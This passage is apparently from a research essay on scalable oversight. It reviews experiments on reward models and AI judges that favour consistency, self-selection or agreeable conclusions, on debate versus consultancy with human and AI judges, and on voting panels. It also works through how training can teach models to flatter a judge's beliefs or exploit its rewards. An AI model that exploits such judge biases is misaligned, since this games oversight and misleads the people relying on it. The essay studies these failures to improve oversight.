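One smaller experiment counts against the idea that these judges grade only the conclusion. When the researchers replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and became extremely neutral. If it scored only on agreement, the answer it favoured should still have won. The transcripts are further evidence, since judges that scored arguments separately often gave equal marks when both sides were well argued. Agreement may still affect scores when there are reasons to weigh.

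The test proposed in the previous section could settle this, preferably with newer models, since the ones in this experiment are old by now.

### What maths reward models respond to

Researchers can find out what a reward model responds to by changing the text it scores. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models for maths. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, a reward model scored them, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring solution was right. They then repeated the selection after removing or swapping parts of the reward model's input.

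The table gives average accuracy over four sets of maths problems. In the first column, the reward model chose among 16 solutions by a Qwen model, and in the second, a different reward model chose among 8 solutions by a weaker Llama model.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen solutions (%) | Llama solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
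| Solution without the problem | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Problem and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |

When the reward models weren't shown the problem, they kept about 80% of their benefit on the Qwen solutions and 70% on the Llama ones. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, but mostly not whether it solves the problem.

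That goes a little too far. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a reader can often reconstruct the problem from it. Giving the reward models a mismatched problem also affected their selections, and on the Llama solutions it made the results slightly worse than no selection. The models clearly use the problem when they have it, but their selections are not much worse without it.

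For the question of reasoning against answer, a different part of the experiment is more informative. The researchers removed all the steps and left only the problem and the final answer. Of all the cuts, this one changed the scores most. A reward model that worked out its own answer and compared it with the one in front of it would hardly have needed the steps. These models evidently depend on the reasoning, or on text that looks like reasoning. (A bare answer is also unlike the solutions they learned from, which could unsettle the scores by itself.)

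A judge that rewards steps that fit together will give a high score to a coherent solution to the wrong problem, whatever its conclusion. This is a bias towards consistency, and a developer who mistook it for a bias towards agreement would look for the wrong remedy. The reward models in the experiment had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

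Some reward models write out reasons before they choose between two answers, so researchers can compare those reasons with a person's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using a dataset of human preferences in which people had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, such as "exceeds the length limit". The model under test listed its five most important reasons, and another model matched them with the human ones, allowing each reason to match only once. The final score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human reasons that the model found.

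In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the name, used hashtags and was too long. The expert also noticed that the second answer had dropped the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 identified three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini identified none of them and instead praised the emoji, the clear labels and the answer's description of itself as under 100 characters.

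The two models would get the same accuracy score on this example, and their accuracy was similar over the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency. We shouldn't expect a score of 1, because two careful people would give partly different reasons for the same choice, and a model can have a good reason that the human didn't think of.

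The training experiments are more worrying. Wang and colleagues rewarded one model only for agreeing with the human verdict, as developers commonly do. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers think the model often chose a winner first and then praised it. This resembles Kunda's account of people building justifications for conclusions they have already reached.

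For another model they multiplied two rewards:

reward = match with the human's reasons × match with the human's verdict

The second factor is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so a judgment with good reasons but the wrong verdict scores 0. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The larger of the two trained models also became more accurate, scoring 82.0% instead of 75.7% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments. When each version was used to train another model, the version that had learned from reasons led to better creative writing.

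Both factors were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A judge's written reasons evidently don't always match its decision, so a developer can't establish that the judge is fair just by reading them.

The experiment shows how a bias towards conclusions a model agrees with could survive training, though it doesn't show that these models had that bias. Their shortcuts were mostly about format and style, and it isn't clear what it would mean to agree or disagree with an advertisement. But if rewarding verdicts alone lets a model skip the evidence whenever an easier clue predicts the verdict, then agreement with the conclusion can serve as that clue wherever the human raters relied on it.

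### How raters' agreement gets into a reward model

The usual method of training a reward model on preference data assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If raters choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds. The gap is the same whether raters preferred A for its quality or because they agreed with its conclusion.

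Suppose two equally good answers take opposite sides on gun control, and each rater prefers the answer they agree with 80% of the time. If the raters split evenly on gun control, their preferences cancel and the two answers get equal scores. But if 70% of them favour gun control, the answer supporting it wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.5 points higher. If all the raters favour gun control, it wins 80% of comparisons and the gap grows to about 1.4 points.

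Now suppose that, among arguments for the same side, raters prefer strong ones to weak ones 75% of the time, a gap of 1.1 points. If the effects of quality and agreement add up and 70% of raters favour gun control, a strong argument against it still scores about 0.6 points higher than a weak argument for it. If all raters favour gun control, the reward model scores the weak argument 0.3 points higher, even though every rater paid attention to quality.

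A group of raters with balanced opinions therefore protects a reward model better than a fair-minded group who all share one opinion, unless the second group is very fair-minded. Balancing the raters only works on questions where developers know the sides. Even then, a model trained to recognise what kind of user it has could learn to tell each side what it wants to hear.

In November 2026, researchers reported that preferred responses were more agreeable than rejected ones in every preference dataset they examined. A reward model trained on such data could learn to reward agreement. The finding doesn't show how much of the preference was mistaken, because agreeing with the user is often correct and a pleasant tone may have value in itself. Being agreeable to the user also differs from sharing the rater's opinion on a disputed matter, although the two coincide when the rater wrote the question.

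### Favouring their own choices and following false cues

AI judges often seem to favour their own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges marked wrong answers as correct more often when they had written those answers themselves, and that a correct reference from an expert narrowed the gap. This may be because a model that makes a mistake when answering will probably repeat it when grading, rather than because it recognises and prefers its own writing. The effect of the reference supports this explanation, which would make the bias a form of agreement.

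Some of this apparent favouritism may not be bias. In an August 2026 study, judges' preference for their own selections vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the answers and how harshly each judge graded. A judge may give its own selections high marks because it chose better answers or because it marks everything generously. The study is the best evidence against the view that AI judges mostly reward what they already favour, but it doesn't rule out bias, because labels about who had written an answer still changed the scores.

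Lukassen and colleagues found that such labels rarely changed the outcome of a comparison. They attributed the worse answer to a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one to an old, weak model. The 2026 judges changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. The two results are compatible because a label can shift a score by too little to change the winner.

Letting a judge gather evidence, for example by running a program instead of guessing whether it works, may not stop it from relying on cues or on what it already believes. In a study from November 2026, judges that could inspect the environment still deferred to a false cue. Evidently, a judge also has to look for the evidence and trust it over what it has been told.

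Deferring to a cue is also different from agreeing with a prior belief. If anything it is the opposite fault, because the judge gives up its own view too easily. How often this happens seems to vary widely with the type of judge. When Lukassen and colleagues added a false statement that 60 to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, the 2026 judges changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27, while Qwen3.8-27B itself changed 6. The decision models don't write an explanation before choosing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does, and in one explanation it wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy. But the decision models also had different training and a different form of request, so we can't tell which of these differences made them easier to sway.

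## Whether debate corrects a judge who starts out wrong

A judge that already favours an answer may never look for reasons against it. In a debate, the debater arguing against that answer supplies those reasons in order to win. That debater will also attack weak arguments for the judge's side. Edwards and Smith's model predicts that the judge would otherwise accept these arguments without much thought. If supporters of debate are right that lies are easier to expose than to defend, the debater with the right answer should usually make the stronger case.

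But the judge still has to give that case its proper weight. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. One debater's case is strong enough to multiply the odds of the right answer by six, and the other's is strong enough to multiply the odds of the wrong answer by three. A fair judge ends up at 3 × 3/6, or 1.5 to 1, still wrong but much less sure. A judge that gives counterarguments half their weight divides by the square root of six instead of by six, and ends up at about 3.7 to 1, more confident in the wrong answer than before the debate. If the same judge had started at 3 to 1 in favour of the right answer, it would have risen to about 10 to 1.

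A fair judge should therefore improve after such a debate whether it starts out right or wrong, while a judge that discounts counterarguments should improve if it starts out right and get worse if it starts out wrong. The result of consultancy depends more on chance, because the judge hears only one consultant, who may be honest or dishonest. A mistaken judge who gets an honest consultant hears the case for the right answer with nobody defending the mistake, which could work better than a debate. But a judge who starts out right may get a dishonest consultant and hear only the case for the wrong answer.

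### People judging claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources. Each format had 448 sessions.

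Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a much larger advantage for mainstream judges than for sceptics (15.2 points against 4.7) because they compare debate with consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

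The two groups also started out about equally accurate, so sceptical judges were not necessarily wrong. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, which is true and easy for a sceptic to believe. To find out what happened to judges who started out wrong, we have to sort the sessions by the judge's first answer, and the published percentages are detailed enough to do this.

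| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, ended right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Started right, ended wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Judges who started out wrong corrected their mistakes equally often with or without debate. Debate helped only the judges who started out right, by making it harder for a dishonest expert to mislead them.

In the consultancies, people were also quite willing to change their minds, and did so more often when they should have. When the consultant argued correctly against a judge's wrong answer, the judge ended up right 75% of the time. When it argued incorrectly against a right answer, the judge was persuaded 51% of the time. The 75% is well above the 45% for debates, as one would expect if a mistaken judge benefits from hearing the right case unopposed, but nobody can arrange that in practice without already knowing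 the answer.

In debates, judges who started out wrong were less likely to switch to the right answer when they were more confident. Those who rated their confidence at 40 or less out of 100 switched 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those who rated it above 70.

Debate judges may have outperformed consultancy judges partly because of practice and selection. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Practice and selection don't explain why the judges' answers improved between the start and end of a debate.

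### Debates on questions with no right answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had models debate moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They first asked each of four debaters for its view five times and took the most common answer as its belief. They kept 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the wording changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and was told to be objective.

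All four debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model for and against that model's belief, without knowing which was which, it found the arguments against the belief clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence. The researchers suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt that the comparison applies to AI.

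The judge's own opinions could explain the mismatch more simply. On a typical question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, regardless of who was arguing. The debaters also tended to agree with one another, for example by consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared these views, debaters arguing for their own beliefs would win even when the other side argued better, because the judge would be grading the conclusion.

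But the researchers didn't ask the judge for its opinion beforehand, so this is a guess. Some of the positions may just be easier to defend, and clarity and relevance are only part of what makes an argument good.

In the same experiment, the researchers let debaters choose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. The debaters often abandoned their own belief and took the judge's side. A mistaken judge can therefore be sure of hearing the best case against its belief only if the rules require a debater to argue it.

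### Ten topics and 507 people

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Each topic had one general question, used to sort people into grounded and erroneous judges, and ten specific questions. For example, someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, it banned such flights. Participants chose between two statements of this kind, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

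The study included 507 people, but they were split across five conditions. This table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after in the three conditions with a single judge. In the last row, the second question was about a different aspect of the same topic.

| | Grounded | Erroneous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Debate (92 people) | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
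| Debate, different question (89 people) | 73.2 → 70.7 | 31.3 → 47.9 | 50.6 → 58.4 |

Only the overall gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. Among the 45 erroneous judges in that condition, 13 switched to the right answer and two switched away from it. On its own, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers ran many such tests, and the result was not significant after they corrected for this (p = 0.16).

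The erroneous judges in this condition also started with unusually low accuracy, at 20%, compared with 30% to 38% in the other four conditions. This may partly be bad luck, which would make the gain look too big. Adding the people in two further conditions who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others gives a steadier estimate. Accuracy among the combined 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, with erroneous judges rising from 28% to 44% and grounded judges from 65% to 70%. Of the 324, 58 switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong.

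The ten-point gain is smaller than the published sixteen points, but it is more convincing because the sample is larger. Both groups improved, as we would expect if the judges were fair but not if they discounted counterarguments. Even after the debate, though, the judges who started out wrong chose the correct answer less than half the time.

These people also weren't strongly attached to their beliefs. Before the debate, the 92 judges in the main condition rated their confidence at 58 out of 100 on average, and the researchers had avoided topics on which people have strong views. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the much larger effects of belief in the research on abortion and gun control. It also doesn't show that reasons alone changed people's minds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 369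 people that argument style also sways debate judges.

Consultancy made human judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after debate. A developer who relied on the judges' confidence would have thought consultancy worked better than debate.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so it was hard to find judges that started out wrong. The researchers assigned beliefs instead. In the judge's standing instructions, they gave it a true or false general belief and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". Before the verdict, they told it to use only this belief and the debate, and to ignore its general knowledge. It could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

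This table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate, including for judges without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Grounded | Erroneous | No assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 85.3 → 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 84.8 → 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 86.4 → 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 92.9 → 96.0 |
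| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 91.8 → 91.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 behaved like the judge that discounts counterarguments, getting better when they started right and worse when they started wrong. GPT-5.2's changes are too large to be chance. Claude's are small enough to be chance, but they went in the same direction when the researchers asked about a different aspect of the topic and in all seven of their experiments with panels of judges.

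Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started right and rose from 11% to 21% when it started wrong. Like the people in the COVID-19 experiment, Claude was swayed more by an expert who had no opponent.

Besides discounting, another possible explanation is that the debate helped the judge follow its instructions. The judge was assigned a belief about the general topic and had to work out which specific statement matched it. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so a reader could tell from the debate which statement matched which belief. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 chose the statement that matched its assigned belief about 85% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 99% of the time when the belief was true and 94% when it was false. A judge that only tried to act as if it held the assigned belief, without weighing any arguments,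 would show the same change.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from both starting points under the same instructions, so they can't only have been staying in character. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 3.5% to 20.2% is less impressive given that it got 92% right on its own, because the arguments only had to move it back toward answers it could already give.

### Wrong by instruction and wrong by itself

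The models without an assigned belief are a better comparison with people when we look only at answers that were wrong before the debate. We again calculated the counts in this table from the published percentages. The row for people covers the 324 participants described above.

| Judge | Wrong by itself, then corrected | Wrong with a false assigned belief, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
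| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |
| All five models | 42 of 115 (37%) | 113 of 877 (13%) |
| People | 58 of 167 (35%) | – |

The models corrected their own mistakes about as often as people did, and they gave up right answers less often, 5% of the time compared with 16% for people. Their overall accuracy barely improved because they had few mistakes to correct, so even a low rate of new mistakes cancelled the gain. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, abandoning 17 right answers and correcting only five wrong ones.

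This weakens the study's contrast between people, who learn from debate, and weaker AI models, which don't. But the numbers are small. Each model judged every debate twice, with the arguments in a different order, so the 115 mistakes come from fewer than 115 questions. A model's own mistakes are also probably on questions it knows little about, where it should be easiest to persuade.

GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its own mistakes and 4% of those made under a false assigned belief. That gap suggests the assigned belief measured obedience more than conviction, and research on implanted beliefs also suggests this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Their methods included writing the belief into the prompt as convincingly as possible and training the model on tens of thousands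 of invented documents that took it for granted. A second model then argued against the belief for four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while the trained models mostly kept it and argued back.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found further signs that a prompted belief is shallow. When an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model went along with a false fact in its prompt, its answer almost always cited the prompt as the source of the claim. The researchers also translated the model's internal numbers into words as it answered, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" kept appearing.

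Even if prompted beliefs give way easily, Claude and GPT-5.2 held on to theirs, probably because their instructions were to keep to the assigned perspective and ignore what they knew. Half of the arguments they read in a debate also supported the false belief. The wording of a prompt seems to matter a great deal. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and pandemic beliefs of their human participants, half of them sceptics, it judged debates more accurately (up to 78.5%) than it did without these personas (69.8%).

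A tester could train the false beliefs into the judge instead. This would not necessarily make debate look better, since the trained beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiment survived an argument that the prompted ones did not. It would also take a lot of training, because each new belief normally needs its own run. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as something it knew, which would require much less training. However, its beliefs were still less able than individually trained ones to withstand repeated challenges, which a debate would involve.

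Carro and colleagues tried to avoid relying on prompts by adjusting the internal numbers of three small open models to resemble those of a suitable character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. On its own, this barely instilled the false beliefs in two of the models. Debate also failed with these small models for a more basic reason, as they favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second.

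Another limitation is that the debaters had little to tell the stronger judges. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew little about supersonic aircraft that GPT-5.2 didn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) hypothesizes that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models on debate verdicts, found that extra rounds of argument helped a judge with its reasoning switched off, but found no such benefit for a normal judge in early trials.

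None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models would presumably answer nearly all of the same questions correctly before the debate, so repeating the experiment with them would reveal little about how they respond to a good argument against their own wrong answer. Testing that would require questions that the judge gets wrong on its own but the debaters can answer.

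### Voting and deliberation

A mistaken judge does less damage if others can outvote it. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have to be right or wrong. It raises accuracy from 60% to 65% when individual judges are usually right, and lowers it from 40% to 35% when they are usually wrong.

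Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of the groups' majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, a gain of 19 points, compared with 13 for individual members. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But groups in which most members were erroneous judges reached only 42% after the debate, or 44% with weighted votes.

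In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate. Discussion didn't improve it further, leaving it at 62%, though their confidence kept rising.

The researchers assigned beliefs so that half of the AI panels had one more grounded judge than erroneous judges, and the other half had one more erroneous judge than grounded judges. If every judge answered according to its assigned belief, exactly half of the individual answers would be correct. The table shows the percentage of correct individual answers at each stage.

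| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Three mixed judges | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Seven mixed judges | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The mixed panels drew on five different models. Only the mixed panel of seven judges improved during deliberation by clearly more than chance would produce. Seven judges did not do reliably better than three.

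The copies of Claude tended to switch to the majority's answer. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the accuracy of the group's decision fell from 49% to 44%. Grounded judges in the minority, who had the right answer, switched somewhat more often than erroneous ones.

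The pattern reversed in mixed panels. With seven judges, 28% of the judges who were wrong and in the minority switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who were right and in the minority gave up the right answer. An obvious explanation is that different models make different mistakes and detect one another's.

The mixed panels may have improved simply because their judges followed the majority. These panels began at about 60%, well above the 50% expected if all judges had followed their assigned beliefs, because more of their erroneous judges ignored the assigned belief. Even in seven-judge panels with a majority of erroneous judges, 53% of the individual answers were correct after the debate. The actual majority was therefore right more often than in the Claude panels, and judges who merely followed it would have improved. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different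 demographic profiles, so the gain can't be attributed to the mix of models alone.

Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with AI judges. Human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all human judges. Judges in the AI panels were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that didn't, whether or not the answers were correct. Judges assigned a wrong belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

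## What a judge that grades conclusions would do to scalable oversight

Oversight through debate or an expert's explanation can improve a judge's verdict only on questions the judge would have gotten wrong alone. On those questions, a judge that grades conclusions will reject the correction because it contradicts what the judge already believes.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions

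The judge's overall accuracy depends on how often it starts out right:

accuracy = *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

Here *p* is the share of questions on which the judge's initial belief is correct, *g* is its accuracy on those questions after hearing the arguments, and *e* is its accuracy on the rest. When Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4, *g* was 93.4% and *e* was 8.1%. If a judge with these accuracies starts with the correct belief on 90% of questions, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 93.4% + 0.1 × 8.1%, or about 85%. That falls to 51% if it starts with the correct belief on half of the questions, and to 25% if it does so on 20%.

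Nearly all of the judge's 85% score comes from questions on which it needed no help. Suppose a second judge has the same *g* but ends up right on 60% of the questions it starts out wrong on. It would score 90% on the familiar questions, only five points more than the first judge. On the hardest set it would score 67%, while the first judge would score 25%. Developers usually have to test judges on questions with known answers, and a capable judge often knows those answers too. Such tests overstate how useful the judge will be on hard questions, and they barely distinguish a judge that accepts corrections from one that doesn't.

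Claude's *e* may be unusually low because it was instructed to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave it strong enough reasons to change its mind. This table adds the AI judges without assigned beliefs and the people from the same study. For them, "starting right" means giving the right answer before the debate.

| Judge | *g* (%) | *e* (%) | Accuracy if *p* = 0.9 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.2 |
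|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 93.4 | 8.1 | 85% | 51% | 25% |
| Five AI judges, own beliefs | 95.3 | 36.5 | 89% | 66% | 48% |
| People | 84.1 | 34.7 | 79% | 59% | 45% |

Judges that accept a fair number of corrections gain most from debate on hard questions. The AI judges with their own beliefs would go from 20% to 48% on the hardest set, but debate would not help them on the easiest set. Claude would have scored 29% on the hardest set before the debate, and the debate would have lowered that by about four points. It appears to gain a little there only if its first answers are assumed to match its assigned belief, which they did not always do.

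The table assumes that *g* and *e* stay the same as questions get harder, which the study did not test. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a *p* of 0.2 requires questions on which the wrong answer is more believable. Training could make such questions more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI research agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

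Human overseers may have benefited from easy tests as well. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They concluded that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They recommend checking whether a method does better than deferring to the model under evaluation, and whether it still works on harder problems.

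### Rewarding agreeable conclusions

Suppose developers train a model on scores from the hypothetical judge that gave a strong argument 8 and a weak one 6 when it accepted the conclusion, but 4 and 2 when it rejected it. The model scores highest by arguing well for conclusions the judge accepts. If such a conclusion is false, good arguments for it may be hard to find, but a weak one still earns 6, while a strong argument for the truth earns only 4.

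A common training method rewards high scores but penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new share of an answer ∝ original share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means a lighter penalty for drifting. Suppose the model originally wrote each of the four kinds of argument a quarter of the time.

| Argument | Score | Before training | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 1 |
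|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, judge agrees | 8 | 25% | 64% | 86% |
| Weak, judge agrees | 6 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Strong, judge disagrees | 4 | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Weak, judge disagrees | 2 | 25% | 3% | 0.2% |

With the lighter penalty, the share of arguments that agree with the judge rises from 50% to 98%, and the share that are strong rises from 50% to 88%. Strong arguments against the judge's view nearly disappear, though they are the most useful for correcting the judge when it is wrong. A developer who checked only the quality of the arguments would miss this and think the training had gone well.

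This result is calculated, not experimental. Real training data probably do reward some agreement, since the preferred responses were the more agreeable ones in every preference dataset examined. Experiments also show that models learn to produce whatever a judge mistakenly rewards. We can infer from these results that an AI judge's opinion on a disputed question would pass into the models it trains.

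### Why more judgments don't remove the error

Random mistakes tend to average out. If a judge's score for the same argument varies by about 2 points from one reading to the next, the average of 100 independent readings varies by only about 0.2. But if the judge adds 4 points every time it agrees with an argument's conclusion, the average for those arguments is still 4 points too high. With more scores from this judge, the trained model only learns the size of the bonus more precisely.

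Voting has a similar limit. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument that a large group will nearly always vote for the right answer. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit, 2003) explains that the theorem assumes each member is right more than half the time and judges independently. A judge with an *e* of 8.1% fails the first condition whenever it starts out believing the wrong answer, and judges who share their beliefs fail the second.

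The next table gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three judges, each with Claude's *g* and *e*. In one panel the judges always share a starting belief, and in the other their starting beliefs are independent. The judges' errors are otherwise independent.

| Share of questions on which each judge starts right | One judge | Three judges, shared beliefs | Three judges, independent beliefs |
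|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| 20% | 25% | 21% | 16% |

Both panels beat a single judge on familiar questions, and the panel with independent beliefs does considerably better than the other. On the hardest questions, both do worse than a single judge, and the independent panel does worst. Independent beliefs protect against a mistake that only one judge makes, but not against one that most judges make. The few judges who start out right would have to persuade the others to correct a shared mistake.

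Even on questions that suit voting, a panel adds little if its members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's error as proportional to

*r*(1 − *r*) × (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*

where *K* is the number of judges, *r* is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It follows that the panel is worth about *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.7, five judges are worth 1.3 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than about 1.4.

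Measured correlations can be higher than that. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took repeated votes from the same model on a deliberately difficult set of comparisons. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also gained less than independent errors would predict. In *SLMJury*, all ten three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

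Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared a typed decision model called Jev with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may only reflect different grading habits, because Jev and the language models tended to give lower ratings than the human raters whose labels counted as correct.

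None of these experiments shows that shared beliefs caused the judges' shared mistakes. The judges may have found the same questions difficult or preferred the same style. But models trained on similar data probably share many beliefs too, and a panel of them would be least useful where those beliefs are false.

### What the theory of debate assumes about the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts how they supported the idea with experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images. That judge lacked information, which is a different problem from being attached to a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain their own mixed results, since debate may help more when it gives a judge new information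 than when the judge has to revise a belief.

Defenders of debate can reply that the judge never has to settle the large question. The UK AI Security Institute describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In recursive forms of debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims and keep narrowing their dispute until the judge can check what remains. For example, a debate about whether a new model is safe might end with a dispute over whether one test result appears in a log file. The judge may have firm opinions about the model but probably has none about the log file. In terms of the formula, the debate replaces a low-*p* question with a high-*p* one, so a low *e* does less damage.

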